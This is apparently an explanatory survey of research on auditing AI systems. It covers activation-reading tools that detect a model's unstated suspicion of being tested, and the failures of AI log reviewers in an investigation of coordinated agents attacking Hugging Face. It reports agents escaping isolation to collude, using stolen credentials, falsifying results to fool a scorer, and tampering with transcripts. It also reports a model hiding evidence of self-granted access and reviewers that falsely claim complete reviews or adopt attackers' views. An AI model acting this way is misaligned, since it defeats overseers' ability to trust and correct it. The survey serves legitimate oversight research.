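A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so evaluators want to detect this suspicion even if the model never writes it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text. They ran 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For each response, they generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the response as showing suspicion if a grader model found a reference to a test in any of them.

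On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as suspicious. On seven of those ten, no response expressed suspicion in writing. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

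The 5% threshold is close to the level of noise. The researchers applied the same method to 50 ordinary coding sessions and flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The method also flags a response if any one of its 50 descriptions qualifies, so wrongly flagging one description in 1,000 would mean wrongly flagging about 5% of responses. A score slightly above the threshold is therefore weak evidence by itself.

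The better evidence comes from experiments that changed how strongly the prompts or the model's activations indicated a test. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the NLA score fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. When they added a direction that represents being in a test to the model's activations, the score rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction. They recommend using the score to compare evaluations and warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

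Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Asking could prompt the model to reread the whole conversation and notice clues it missed the first time, and a deceptive model might lie. Reading a single activation avoids the first problem more clearly than the second, because the verbalizer, which writes the NLA's descriptions, is an adapted copy of the model.

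Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they argue that these experiments don't show that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way. The objection is fair, especially for the capability evaluations, where a model could recognise a familiar type of exam question without drawing any conclusion from it.

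An auditor cares more about whether the state affected the model's behaviour. The evaluator could suppress it during the blackmail scenario and see whether the model still declines. If the model resorted to blackmail, its good behaviour would have depended on the state, whatever one calls it. If nothing changed, the model may have recognised the test without acting on it. The evaluator would also have to rule out that suppressing the state had disturbed something else.

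### Identifying a state without explaining it

The dispute over evaluation awareness is one case of a general objection to NLAs. An NLA's training rewards a description if a second model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that this test checks whether a description picks out the right state, but not whether it is right about what that state does.

They give the example of a description with two parts: a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would barely change the reconstructed activation. The second part can raise the score only by bringing the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

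An auditor usually cares most about why the model acted. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to give itself greater access to a system and then removed the evidence. The NLA's descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A good event log could establish the clean-up, but the NLA adds a claim about motive, which is the kind of claim that reconstruction can't check.

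Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on the specific claims in a description, using a publicly released NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, although the descriptions as a whole gave good reconstructions. The reconstructions evidently depended mostly on the general subject of the text.

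The test is insensitive, so 2% is a lower bound. In a related check, Dingeto looked for a topic known to be in the activation and recovered it only 28% of the time. If the test detected specific claims at that rate, the true share would still be only about 7.5%. Larger NLAs may do better, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a good score supports any particular sentence.

False statements in a description can even help an NLA reconstruct the activation. Dingeto also trained NLAs on artificial stories and sales records for which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the two halves of the NLA developed a private code, in which false statements carried information that only the NLA's own reconstructor could use. For example, "the buyer wants a lamp" might come to mean that the seller is in a hurry. An independently trained reconstructor relied far less on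 the false statements but still used the true ones.

This qualifies Anthropic's finding that its NLAs showed little sign of a private code. Anthropic tested for one by paraphrasing, shuffling and translating the descriptions, but they would still mention the lamp after any of these changes. Running the descriptions through an independent reconstructor would be a stronger test for Anthropic's models too.

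### Editing a description and watching the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases by means other than reconstruction, and they never claimed that a good reconstruction proves a description true. In the most relevant check, the rhyme experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and altered the model's activation to match. The model produced the new rhyme about half the time.

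This is good evidence that the activation had something to do with the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the model had planned to write "rabbit". A strong push towards mice might produce "mouse" whatever the model had planned. The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, but the edit had no effect on what Opus 4.6 wrote. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the failure on Opus 4.6 may only mean that they chose the wrong layer.

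A second experiment avoids part of this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. When the researchers edited those descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, and changed the model's activation to match, the model gave odd answers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

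The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so the result is harder to dismiss as a push towards a particular word. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the altered model may be responding as it would to a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. That would show a causal connection between the activation and the answer, but not that the model had held a belief about rewards. They also point out that the evidence comes from watching the model and that the reconstruction score adds nothing to it.

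They are clearly right on the second point. The first matters less to an auditor, who can report that a state affected the output without settling whether it was a belief. The auditor does need evidence that the original state was necessary, and adding a new one can't provide that. For the loan agent, the auditor would remove the state that the description calls "immigrant applicant" and check whether the refusal rate falls. If it does, and removing an unrelated state of the same size has no such effect, the description has passed a serious test.

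Šekrst and Geld propose a routine for including such tests in an audit. The auditor edits each claim about what a state does and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the auditor marks the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor uses the difference to alter the model and compares the result with what the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld would also list claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, so that readers can see which ones the score supports.

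They worry that no such check exists for hidden goals and strategic deception, where auditors most want NLAs to work. The limitation is serious, but it doesn't affect every audit. An examiner who reads "immigrant applicant" can change the details that suggest foreign origin and rerun the application, but nobody has an equally simple way to remove a suspected plan from a model.

### Information beyond the input text

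A true description may give an auditor no new information. If the loan form lists a foreign phone number, any competent reader might conclude that the applicant comes from abroad. If an NLA's description includes the same conclusion, the agent may have inferred it, or the NLA may have decoded the phone number from the activation and generated the conclusion itself.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older tools for this problem. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training. The researchers call information privileged if an outsider can get it only by looking inside the model. They tested the tools with questions about facts such as a country's currency, and for comparison gave the same questions to an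 ordinary copy of the model that saw only the original text.

| What answered the questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, reading activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, reading activations | 38% | 27% |
| The same model, reading only the text | 64% | 68% |

On average, neither tool beat the copy that had no access to activations. The researchers then trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations. Answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate as LIT's on most question types. A tool could therefore do well on such tests by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

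To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues also used cases in which the tool had information that the model under study lacked. The tool often used that information in its answers. This error could be serious in an audit because a tool that associates a postcode with immigrants might report that association even if the loan agent had never made it.

These results concern older tools, and there is some evidence that NLAs do better. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying essay writers' native languages, bloggers' ages and the period of old books from NLA descriptions than from the texts themselves. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with the descriptions. An auditor could use Opus to find out what a reader might infer from the text, but not what Qwen3-8B had inferred.

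In the hidden-motive audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the NLA's output mentioned reward models, but output from NLAs trained on a later layer never did. The first NLA began as a copy of the target model, so its output could have mentioned reward models whatever the activations contained. But if the later-layer NLAs also began as copies, as Anthropic's method requires, knowledge carried over from the target can't fully explain the mentions.

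A cleaner experiment would use one NLA to describe the activations of two versions of the loan agent as they read the same form. Only one version would have learned to treat the postcode as a sign of risk. If the NLA mentioned risk only for that version, its description would contain information about the agent that couldn't be inferred from the form. Mentioning risk for both would mean the NLA was adding an association that it had learned itself.

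### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

A description that explains a decision should help a reader predict what would have changed it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a large test on this idea in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). The test used odd behaviour that models showed in response to realistic prompts, most of them from real conversations, so nobody had planted the causes.

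In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, which had two inputs named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made it in only one of 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the mistakes.

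The investigator typically ran 10 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would substantially change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

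None of the three tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the researchers varied how often Opus could use each tool and how many tokens it could examine. AUROC never changed by more than 0.012, and every result was consistent with no effect. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the instructions and settings, without success.

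The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the true claims, so Opus had to guess at the connection. Sometimes a description led Opus to the right answer, but about as often it left out the relevant information or misled Opus.

A description can fail this test and still be true. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities, and warns that a persuasive explanation can misrepresent how a model decided. A true description can also be unhelpful if the transcript already makes the cause obvious. But the claims in this test included many causes that were not obvious, and an auditor would want help with those.

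Bazzani and Mossing obtained a related result with hints. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a question with the square beside a wrong answer. An AI judge used the NLA's description of the last square to decide whether the hint had caused the model's mistake. Neither longer training nor any of the researchers' changes to the NLA's design improved the judge's performance. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

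An activation may not show what caused a decision, because it records the state of one run, whereas a claim about a cause compares that run with another in which something was different. A model can produce its answer without computing the second run. The causal connection might still be detectable in the model's weights or in the path from one activation to the next, but current NLAs don't describe these.

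Karvonen and colleagues also suggest why the same tools did well in audits of planted motives. A model trained to keep a secret word represents that word even when nothing in the conversation suggests it, so the word stands out. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so a description that mentions the cause looks unremarkable. In the loan case, an auditor would expect the description to mention the applicant's address whether or not the address influenced the refusal.

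Their results also weaken the case for NLAs as a source of ideas. The researchers described four puzzling behaviours that Anthropic had investigated with NLAs, including the replies in the wrong language, and asked two older Claude models for likely causes. For each behaviour, the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An auditor might get the same leads from a chatbot. But the researchers wrote the descriptions after learning the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

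Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changing a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own. On this evidence, the loan agent's account of whether the postcode mattered deserves no more trust than an account from another model trained on the agent's past decisions.

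The test covered only two target models, both much smaller than the leading ones, and only causes that an edit to the prompt could reveal. The tools could read activations but not change them, since changing them would have come close to running the experiment. NLAs might help more with causes that no edit can isolate, such as a model's unwritten suspicion that it is being tested, but those answers are hard to confirm. A tool that improved predictions on a test like this one would give auditors a reason to trust it in cases they can't check.

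An examiner who can change the prompt can often do so cheaply. A full investigation in the main test cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, not counting the cost of running the target. At that rate, investigating fifty loan applications a day would cost about $95 a day. However, the method finds only large effects. With 30 attempts per prompt, an examiner could not distinguish a postcode that raised the refusal rate by three percentage points from random variation, and would need something like the thousand paired applications to find it.

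### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy for unreliable descriptions is to change the model that the auditor wants to read. The method, called RECAP, has developers choose in advance which content should stay readable. During training they attach simple formulas to one of the model's layers and penalise the model if the formulas can't recover that content:

training loss = error in predicting text + *w* × error in recovering the chosen content

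The weight *w* sets how much readability counts. After training, an auditor can fit a new probe to the activations and compare its output with the NLA's description, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the training formulas, which the model might have learned to satisfy in some unhelpful way.

In the artificial stories, new NLAs described the chosen content almost perfectly and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, NLAs stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with a near-zero rate without RECAP. The probe was more reliable, ranking a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without this training.

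Dingeto then edited descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused. The probe still separated lies from true statements 95% of the time, but on the ordinary model it did little better than chance. An auditor with RECAP would therefore have a check that doesn't depend on either half of the NLA.

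Dingeto calls a claim faithful if it is true of the activation and the reconstruction depends on it, and explicitly leaves out whether the claim describes what the model goes on to do. RECAP could therefore help an auditor confirm that the loan agent represented the applicant's nationality. To learn whether nationality affected the decision, the auditor would still have to change something and see whether the refusal rate changed.

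RECAP also covers only content that someone thought to choose, and only a developer can apply it. The choice could have side effects. For example, a bank that asked for nationality to stay readable would train its agent to keep nationality available at that layer, where later layers could use it. Before adopting RECAP for such a purpose, the developer should run the paired applications on the agent with and without it, to check that it hasn't made the agent more biased.

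## What AI reviewers of logs miss, invent and distort

People who argue for letting AI read the logs assume that humans will check what it finds. In the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, there was so much text that the investigators could check only a small part of the AI's work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack the site together and describe the mistakes their own AI reviewers made. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

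### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. An estimated 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Most apparently did so to learn how OpenAI's software would score the test. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

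The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, with written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board with over 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if the average were one million, one person would need about 67,600 hours to read them all, or nearly 38 years of full-time work.

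The messages were also hard to understand out of context because the agents wrote them as strings of abbreviations. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of some large project, and didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name.

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading. The investigators ran twelve scanners, which they call sweeps, over all the transcripts. In each sweep, the model listed the entries that showed a given behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. These agents often managed trees of further agents. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, according to Wijk and colleagues. The investigators had little time to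 read the final analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

### Incomplete and falsified records

On their first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they later had an AI agent search those transcripts for 15 messages that agents had written about the attack. It found three matches. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six, so the AI agent had missed half of the matches. In a larger test, OpenAI traced only 25% of about 300 messages to those transcripts.

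OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators repeated the test with 100 random messages. The AI agent located the exact action behind 93 of them and identified the likely author for six more. With one failure in 100, the true success rate could be as low as about 95%. Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of what happened on the board.

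Tracing messages is a good check even when an AI agent does it, because a person can easily confirm a match by looking for the message's text in the action. The agent may miss a match, but it can't easily invent one. The agent inferred the six likely authors from names and context, so they are less certain.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to learn the time. OpenAI looked up 20 exact times for comparison. The ten times that software had read directly from the transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten estimated for actions in between were right to within a few minutes. In a larger test, the investigators removed known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error over about 139,000 cases was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Known times tend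 to cluster, so errors are probably larger where they are sparse. An auditor who wants to know which agent acted first should check how many known times lie nearby.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained results the agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the falsification was meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they acknowledge that a successful enough attempt might leave no trace in a transcript.

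A reviewer that accurately summarises a false result still misleads its reader. Cryptographic seals like NovaFabric's don't solve this, because an entry may have been false when it was sealed. An auditor needs a separate record that the agent couldn't influence. For example, if a transcript shows that the bank's loan agent fetched a credit report, the credit agency's own log should show the request.

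### Four kinds of error

Wijk and colleagues had three worries about relying so heavily on AI reviewers. The reviewers may have made mistakes that nobody caught. They may have skewed the investigators' impressions, because GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. They may also have lied, since agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack.

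The errors found so far, in this investigation and in controlled studies, can be sorted into four kinds:

| Error | What the auditor receives | A check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A report that leaves out relevant material | Compare the reviewer's own log with what it claims to have read, and test it on known cases |
| Invention | A claim that nothing in the record supports | Require exact evidence and have software or a person confirm it |
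| Wrong emphasis | True statements that give a false idea of what is common or important | Read a random sample as well as the top findings, and repeat the analysis with other instructions |
| Borrowed viewpoint | The reviewed agent's own account, presented as a finding | Have a reviewer judge the actions without seeing that account |

### Omission

Missing material is hard to notice because nothing in the finished report looks wrong. In the Hugging Face investigation, an AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators didn't realise for some time. An early sweep for deception failed to detect the falsified results, which the investigators discovered in follow-up work. They then added a sweep specifically for falsified results, which flagged 96 transcripts but missed several cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that had started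 the message board.

Known cases can also help an auditor estimate how much a sweep has missed. Suppose the investigators had learned of 20 falsified transcripts from other evidence, and the sweep caught 15 of them. They could estimate that it catches about three quarters of all cases, so its 96 flags imply a total of roughly 128. The real total would probably be higher, because known cases tend to be easier to find.

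AI reviewers sometimes miss problems because they never open the relevant file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five reviewing tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task's files contained one to four planted defects and fitted within every model's reading limit. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The study counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

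By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer in the Hugging Face case, left files unopened in 59 of its 100 runs. Of those 59 reports, 34 claimed a complete review, 22 didn't mention the gap and three disclosed it.

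Agents that wrongly claimed that their review was complete missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence, and 1.8% of the rest. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding and used documents and code rather than agent logs, so the rates in an audit could be quite different.

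Splitting the work among several agents, as the reviewers at OpenAI often did, doesn't solve the problem. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to delegate. More of the reviews then covered every file, but the agents still didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model.

An AI reviewer leaves a log of its own. Smyth and colleagues used ordinary software to work out from these logs which files each agent had opened, and an auditor could do the same before reading the reviewer's report. If the report covers 200 loan files and the log shows that the reviewer opened 140, the auditor knows which 60 to send back. But a reviewer can open a file without reading all of it. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

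Using several models can also reduce omissions. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers look for faults in tests of AI agents by comparing each task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and software setup. Human experts had independently identified 24 faults in 50 biology tasks. The best single model matched 13 of them exactly (54.2%), while five models together matched 20 (83.3%). All five also noticed that one reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not flagged.

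Combining the models made the list to check longer. The five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, on those 50 tasks. Sorting through the ones that didn't match the experts' list took under an hour, but an auditor with 10,000 transcripts would have far more to sort. Combining models also can't recover faults that all of them miss, and all five missed one of the 24 faults.

### Invention

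One of the AI agents at OpenAI described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Vague instructions seem to have made such inventions more likely. When the investigators asked an agent to search the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up, although it found some real conflicts between agents. Narrow questions produced false alarms too. A search for agents that had considered alerting people returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real.

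Instructions can also introduce a false claim directly. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, and filed a report. In half the runs, the experiment added a fault at one of the first five steps. An AI auditor then read the reports.

At first, the auditor's instructions wrongly stated that every run contained a fault. In faultless runs where none of the six agents had reported a problem, the auditor still alleged a fault 62.3% of the time for one set of agents and 83.3% for the other. Arslan regards this as obedience to a false instruction rather than fabrication. When new instructions said that there might be no fault, the auditor alleged none in 7,996 runs of this kind. Someone who asks an AI reviewer "Where did the loan agent discriminate?" should therefore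 expect an answer whether or not the agent did.

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested a stricter remedy, in which a reviewer can change a decision only if software confirms the reviewer's evidence. An agent had to rule out any of seven policies that failed to protect one group's interests, then choose the remaining policy that was best for everyone. The reviewers were two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. When they could overrule the agent freely, each replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones.

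Ali then let a replacement take effect only if the reviewer gave figures showing that the original choice broke the protective rule and the new one didn't, and if software confirmed those figures. All 96 correct choices remained in place, and the reviewers repaired rule-breaking choices as well as before. However, they could no longer improve a choice that obeyed the rule but wasn't the best. In a second set of tasks, about selecting public projects, accuracy on such choices therefore fell by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral.

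Giving reviewers the option to leave the decision alone was less dependable. In a further test with that option, Qwen kept all 48 correct choices, while Mistral replaced every one. Both models are much weaker than those an auditor would probably use, so the error rates may not carry over, but the safeguard doesn't depend on the model being good. An auditor could reject any claim that the loan agent broke the 40% guideline unless software finds the figures in the file, but claims about why the agent acted rarely come with figures that software can check.

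### Wrong emphasis

A report can give the wrong impression even when every line is accurate. The AI agents' reports at OpenAI were long and hard to follow, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues fear that the examples these agents chose also made the attackers look better coordinated and more impressive than they were.

Numbers can also mislead, because they depend on how the reviewer interprets a definition. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria and counted some other ways of fooling the scorer.

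The background material that an AI auditor receives can matter even more. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026) studied auditors that set up tests rather than read logs. The auditor model invents a programming task and plays both the user and the computer system, while a second model works on the task. Three other models then score the result from 1 to 10 for a given behaviour, such as reward hacking (using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task).

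Slater and colleagues gave some auditors transcripts of the tested model's earlier behaviour, expecting these to help. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5, the average reward-hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. But the auditors had also received a short summary of the research behind the transcripts, and that summary alone produced most of the increase, probably by giving them ideas for tests. Giving the auditors a real software project as inspiration sometimes lowered the score, which fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself.

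Each of these averages comes from 20 audits, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study. Even so, a company could make the same model look much better or worse by changing what it gives the auditor. Auditors that read logs may be less sensitive to this material, since the transcripts are already fixed, but the risk is serious enough that an auditor should disclose the instructions and background material with the result.

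Longer records don't reliably improve a review. Tu and colleagues gave AI reviewers the programs that agents had written for each task, along with the results and logs. On one collection of scientific tasks, this helped four of five models find more of the 12 confirmed faults. GPT-5.4's share rose from 58.3% to 83.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 58.3%. The same kind of material had mixed effects on the biology tasks. These same reviewers had originally discovered the 12 faults, so the percentages probably overstate how well they find faults.

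Ali asked reviewers to copy one more figure into their record for the policy they recommended. Over 288 cases, the number of exactly right decisions rose from 24 to 34 for Mistral and fell from 23 to 17 for Qwen. Mistral also broke the protective rule more often. These results, and the fact that GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations after seeing the full reasoning, suggest testing extra material on known cases before adding it to an audit.

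### Borrowed viewpoint

During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it sound harmless. The AI reviewer's write-up did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to look again, it replied that the first write-up might have overstated the problem, because the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the board and, as far as it knew, might have had the project owner's approval too.

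The second opinion was worse than the first, apparently because both reviewers judged the attack by the attackers' standards. A transcript is mostly the agent's own account of what it is doing and why, so a reviewer reading millions of tokens of it sees plenty of justification and little from the victim's side.

Arslan's experiment measured a similar effect. Each agent's report included a line naming a step as the likely start of the fault. In many of the faulty runs, none of the agents named the right step. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the auditor found the right step in only 4.1% of those runs, although guessing would have found it in 20%. The same auditor got 60.3% right when it read the original documents instead of the reports, so it was able to find the fault, but the agents' suggestions misled it.

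Arslan then deleted only the line with the suspected step and left the rest of each report unchanged. Accuracy in those runs rose to 45.2%. In runs where an agent had named the right step, however, it fell from 70.5% to 55.7%. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agents' suggestions are wrong, the overall change in percentage points is:

*p* × 41.2 − (1 − *p*) × 14.7

This is positive when *p* is above about 26%. An auditor could estimate *p* from past cases where the true cause is known and hide the agents' conclusions only if they are often wrong.

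Stronger auditors had the same problem. When no agent in the GPT-4.1 mini chain had named the right step, GPT-5 found it in 5.0% of runs with the line and 28.1% without it, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% and 52.5%. When Arslan repeated the experiment with a simulated chain of software suppliers, deleting wrong suggestions helped even more, and deleting correct ones did no clear harm, apparently because the rest of the record contained enough evidence. Both settings were artificial, and Arslan began the study to test a different hypothesis, which failed. But deleting wrong suggestions helped in every repetition.

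The auditor also repeated false alarms raised by the agents. In runs with no fault where at least one agent had wrongly reported a problem, it blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time for one set of agents and 62.6% for the other.

In the bank example, the credit-checking agent left out that a default belonged to somebody else. If the agent that writes the recommendation reports "suspected origin: applicant's form", an AI auditor may well blame the form. The bank could have one reviewer read the agents' reports and another read only the form, the credit report and the messages between agents, then investigate wherever the reviewers disagree. In the Hugging Face case, a reviewer could have judged the submitted code and its description without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The reasoning would still be useful afterwards, to find out whether the agent had known what it was doing.

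### A reviewer that had taken part

A deceptive reviewer could produce any of these errors on purpose. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly joined out-of-bounds activity. Wijk and colleagues point out that reading about this activity might have made the same model more inclined to cooperate with those agents when it reviewed the logs. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but are not confident they would have detected any.

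Reassuring findings are the most exposed to this problem. According to the sweeps, the agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but hardly ever about deceiving people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. If the reviewer had played down attempts to deceive people, the investigators would have seen much the same result. A damaging finding is less exposed because it comes with passages that a person can read.

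A model from another developer would have been a more independent reviewer, but OpenAI provided the free computing for GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor can also plant transcripts with known misconduct in the set and check whether the reviewer reports them. A reviewer that misses them is unreliable, whatever the reason, but passing the test doesn't rule out deception, because the reviewer may have recognised the planted transcripts.

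### What the investigators could rely on

Wijk and colleagues reply that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. But they think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors. Although better instructions helped somewhat, the investigators are still less sure of their conclusions than they would be about an incident small enough to study by hand.

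Their reply is a convincing reason to use AI reviewers, but some findings are still less reliable than others. Anyone with the data can confirm that a particular agent wrote one of the 93 traced messages. The evidence about motives is weaker. An AI agent reviewed the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators had no time to inspect those labels in detail.

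## Do human reviewers notice when an explanation is wrong?

Unless a company fully automates its oversight, someone eventually reads an account of what a model did and decides whether to believe it. That person sees very little of the record. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags before people review them.

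In experiments, readers often accept wrong explanations, particularly ones that leave something out. They are better at noticing errors when the explanation points directly to evidence they can check.

### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to discount information that contradicts its output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines the two kinds of error this bias leads to. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a loan officer confirms a refusal based on someone else's default. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

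Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that underreliance can do as much harm, although researchers study it less.

To measure overreliance, experimenters need outputs they know are wrong, so they usually plant errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, counts a participant as overreliant if they accept an AI-written draft with an error in it, and as underreliant if they object to a sound one.

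Some studies use a cruder measure, the share of people's decisions that match the AI's, right or wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used it to measure automation bias in people deciding parole cases with an AI's advice. The share was 58.9% without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a large drop would have been hard to interpret, because participants might have stopped following good advice.

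### The early experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested whether people work better with a model whose workings they can see. In a series of experiments, about 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either a few facts about each apartment or many, and participants saw either its full formula or only its result. People who saw the formula of the simpler model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much to take in.

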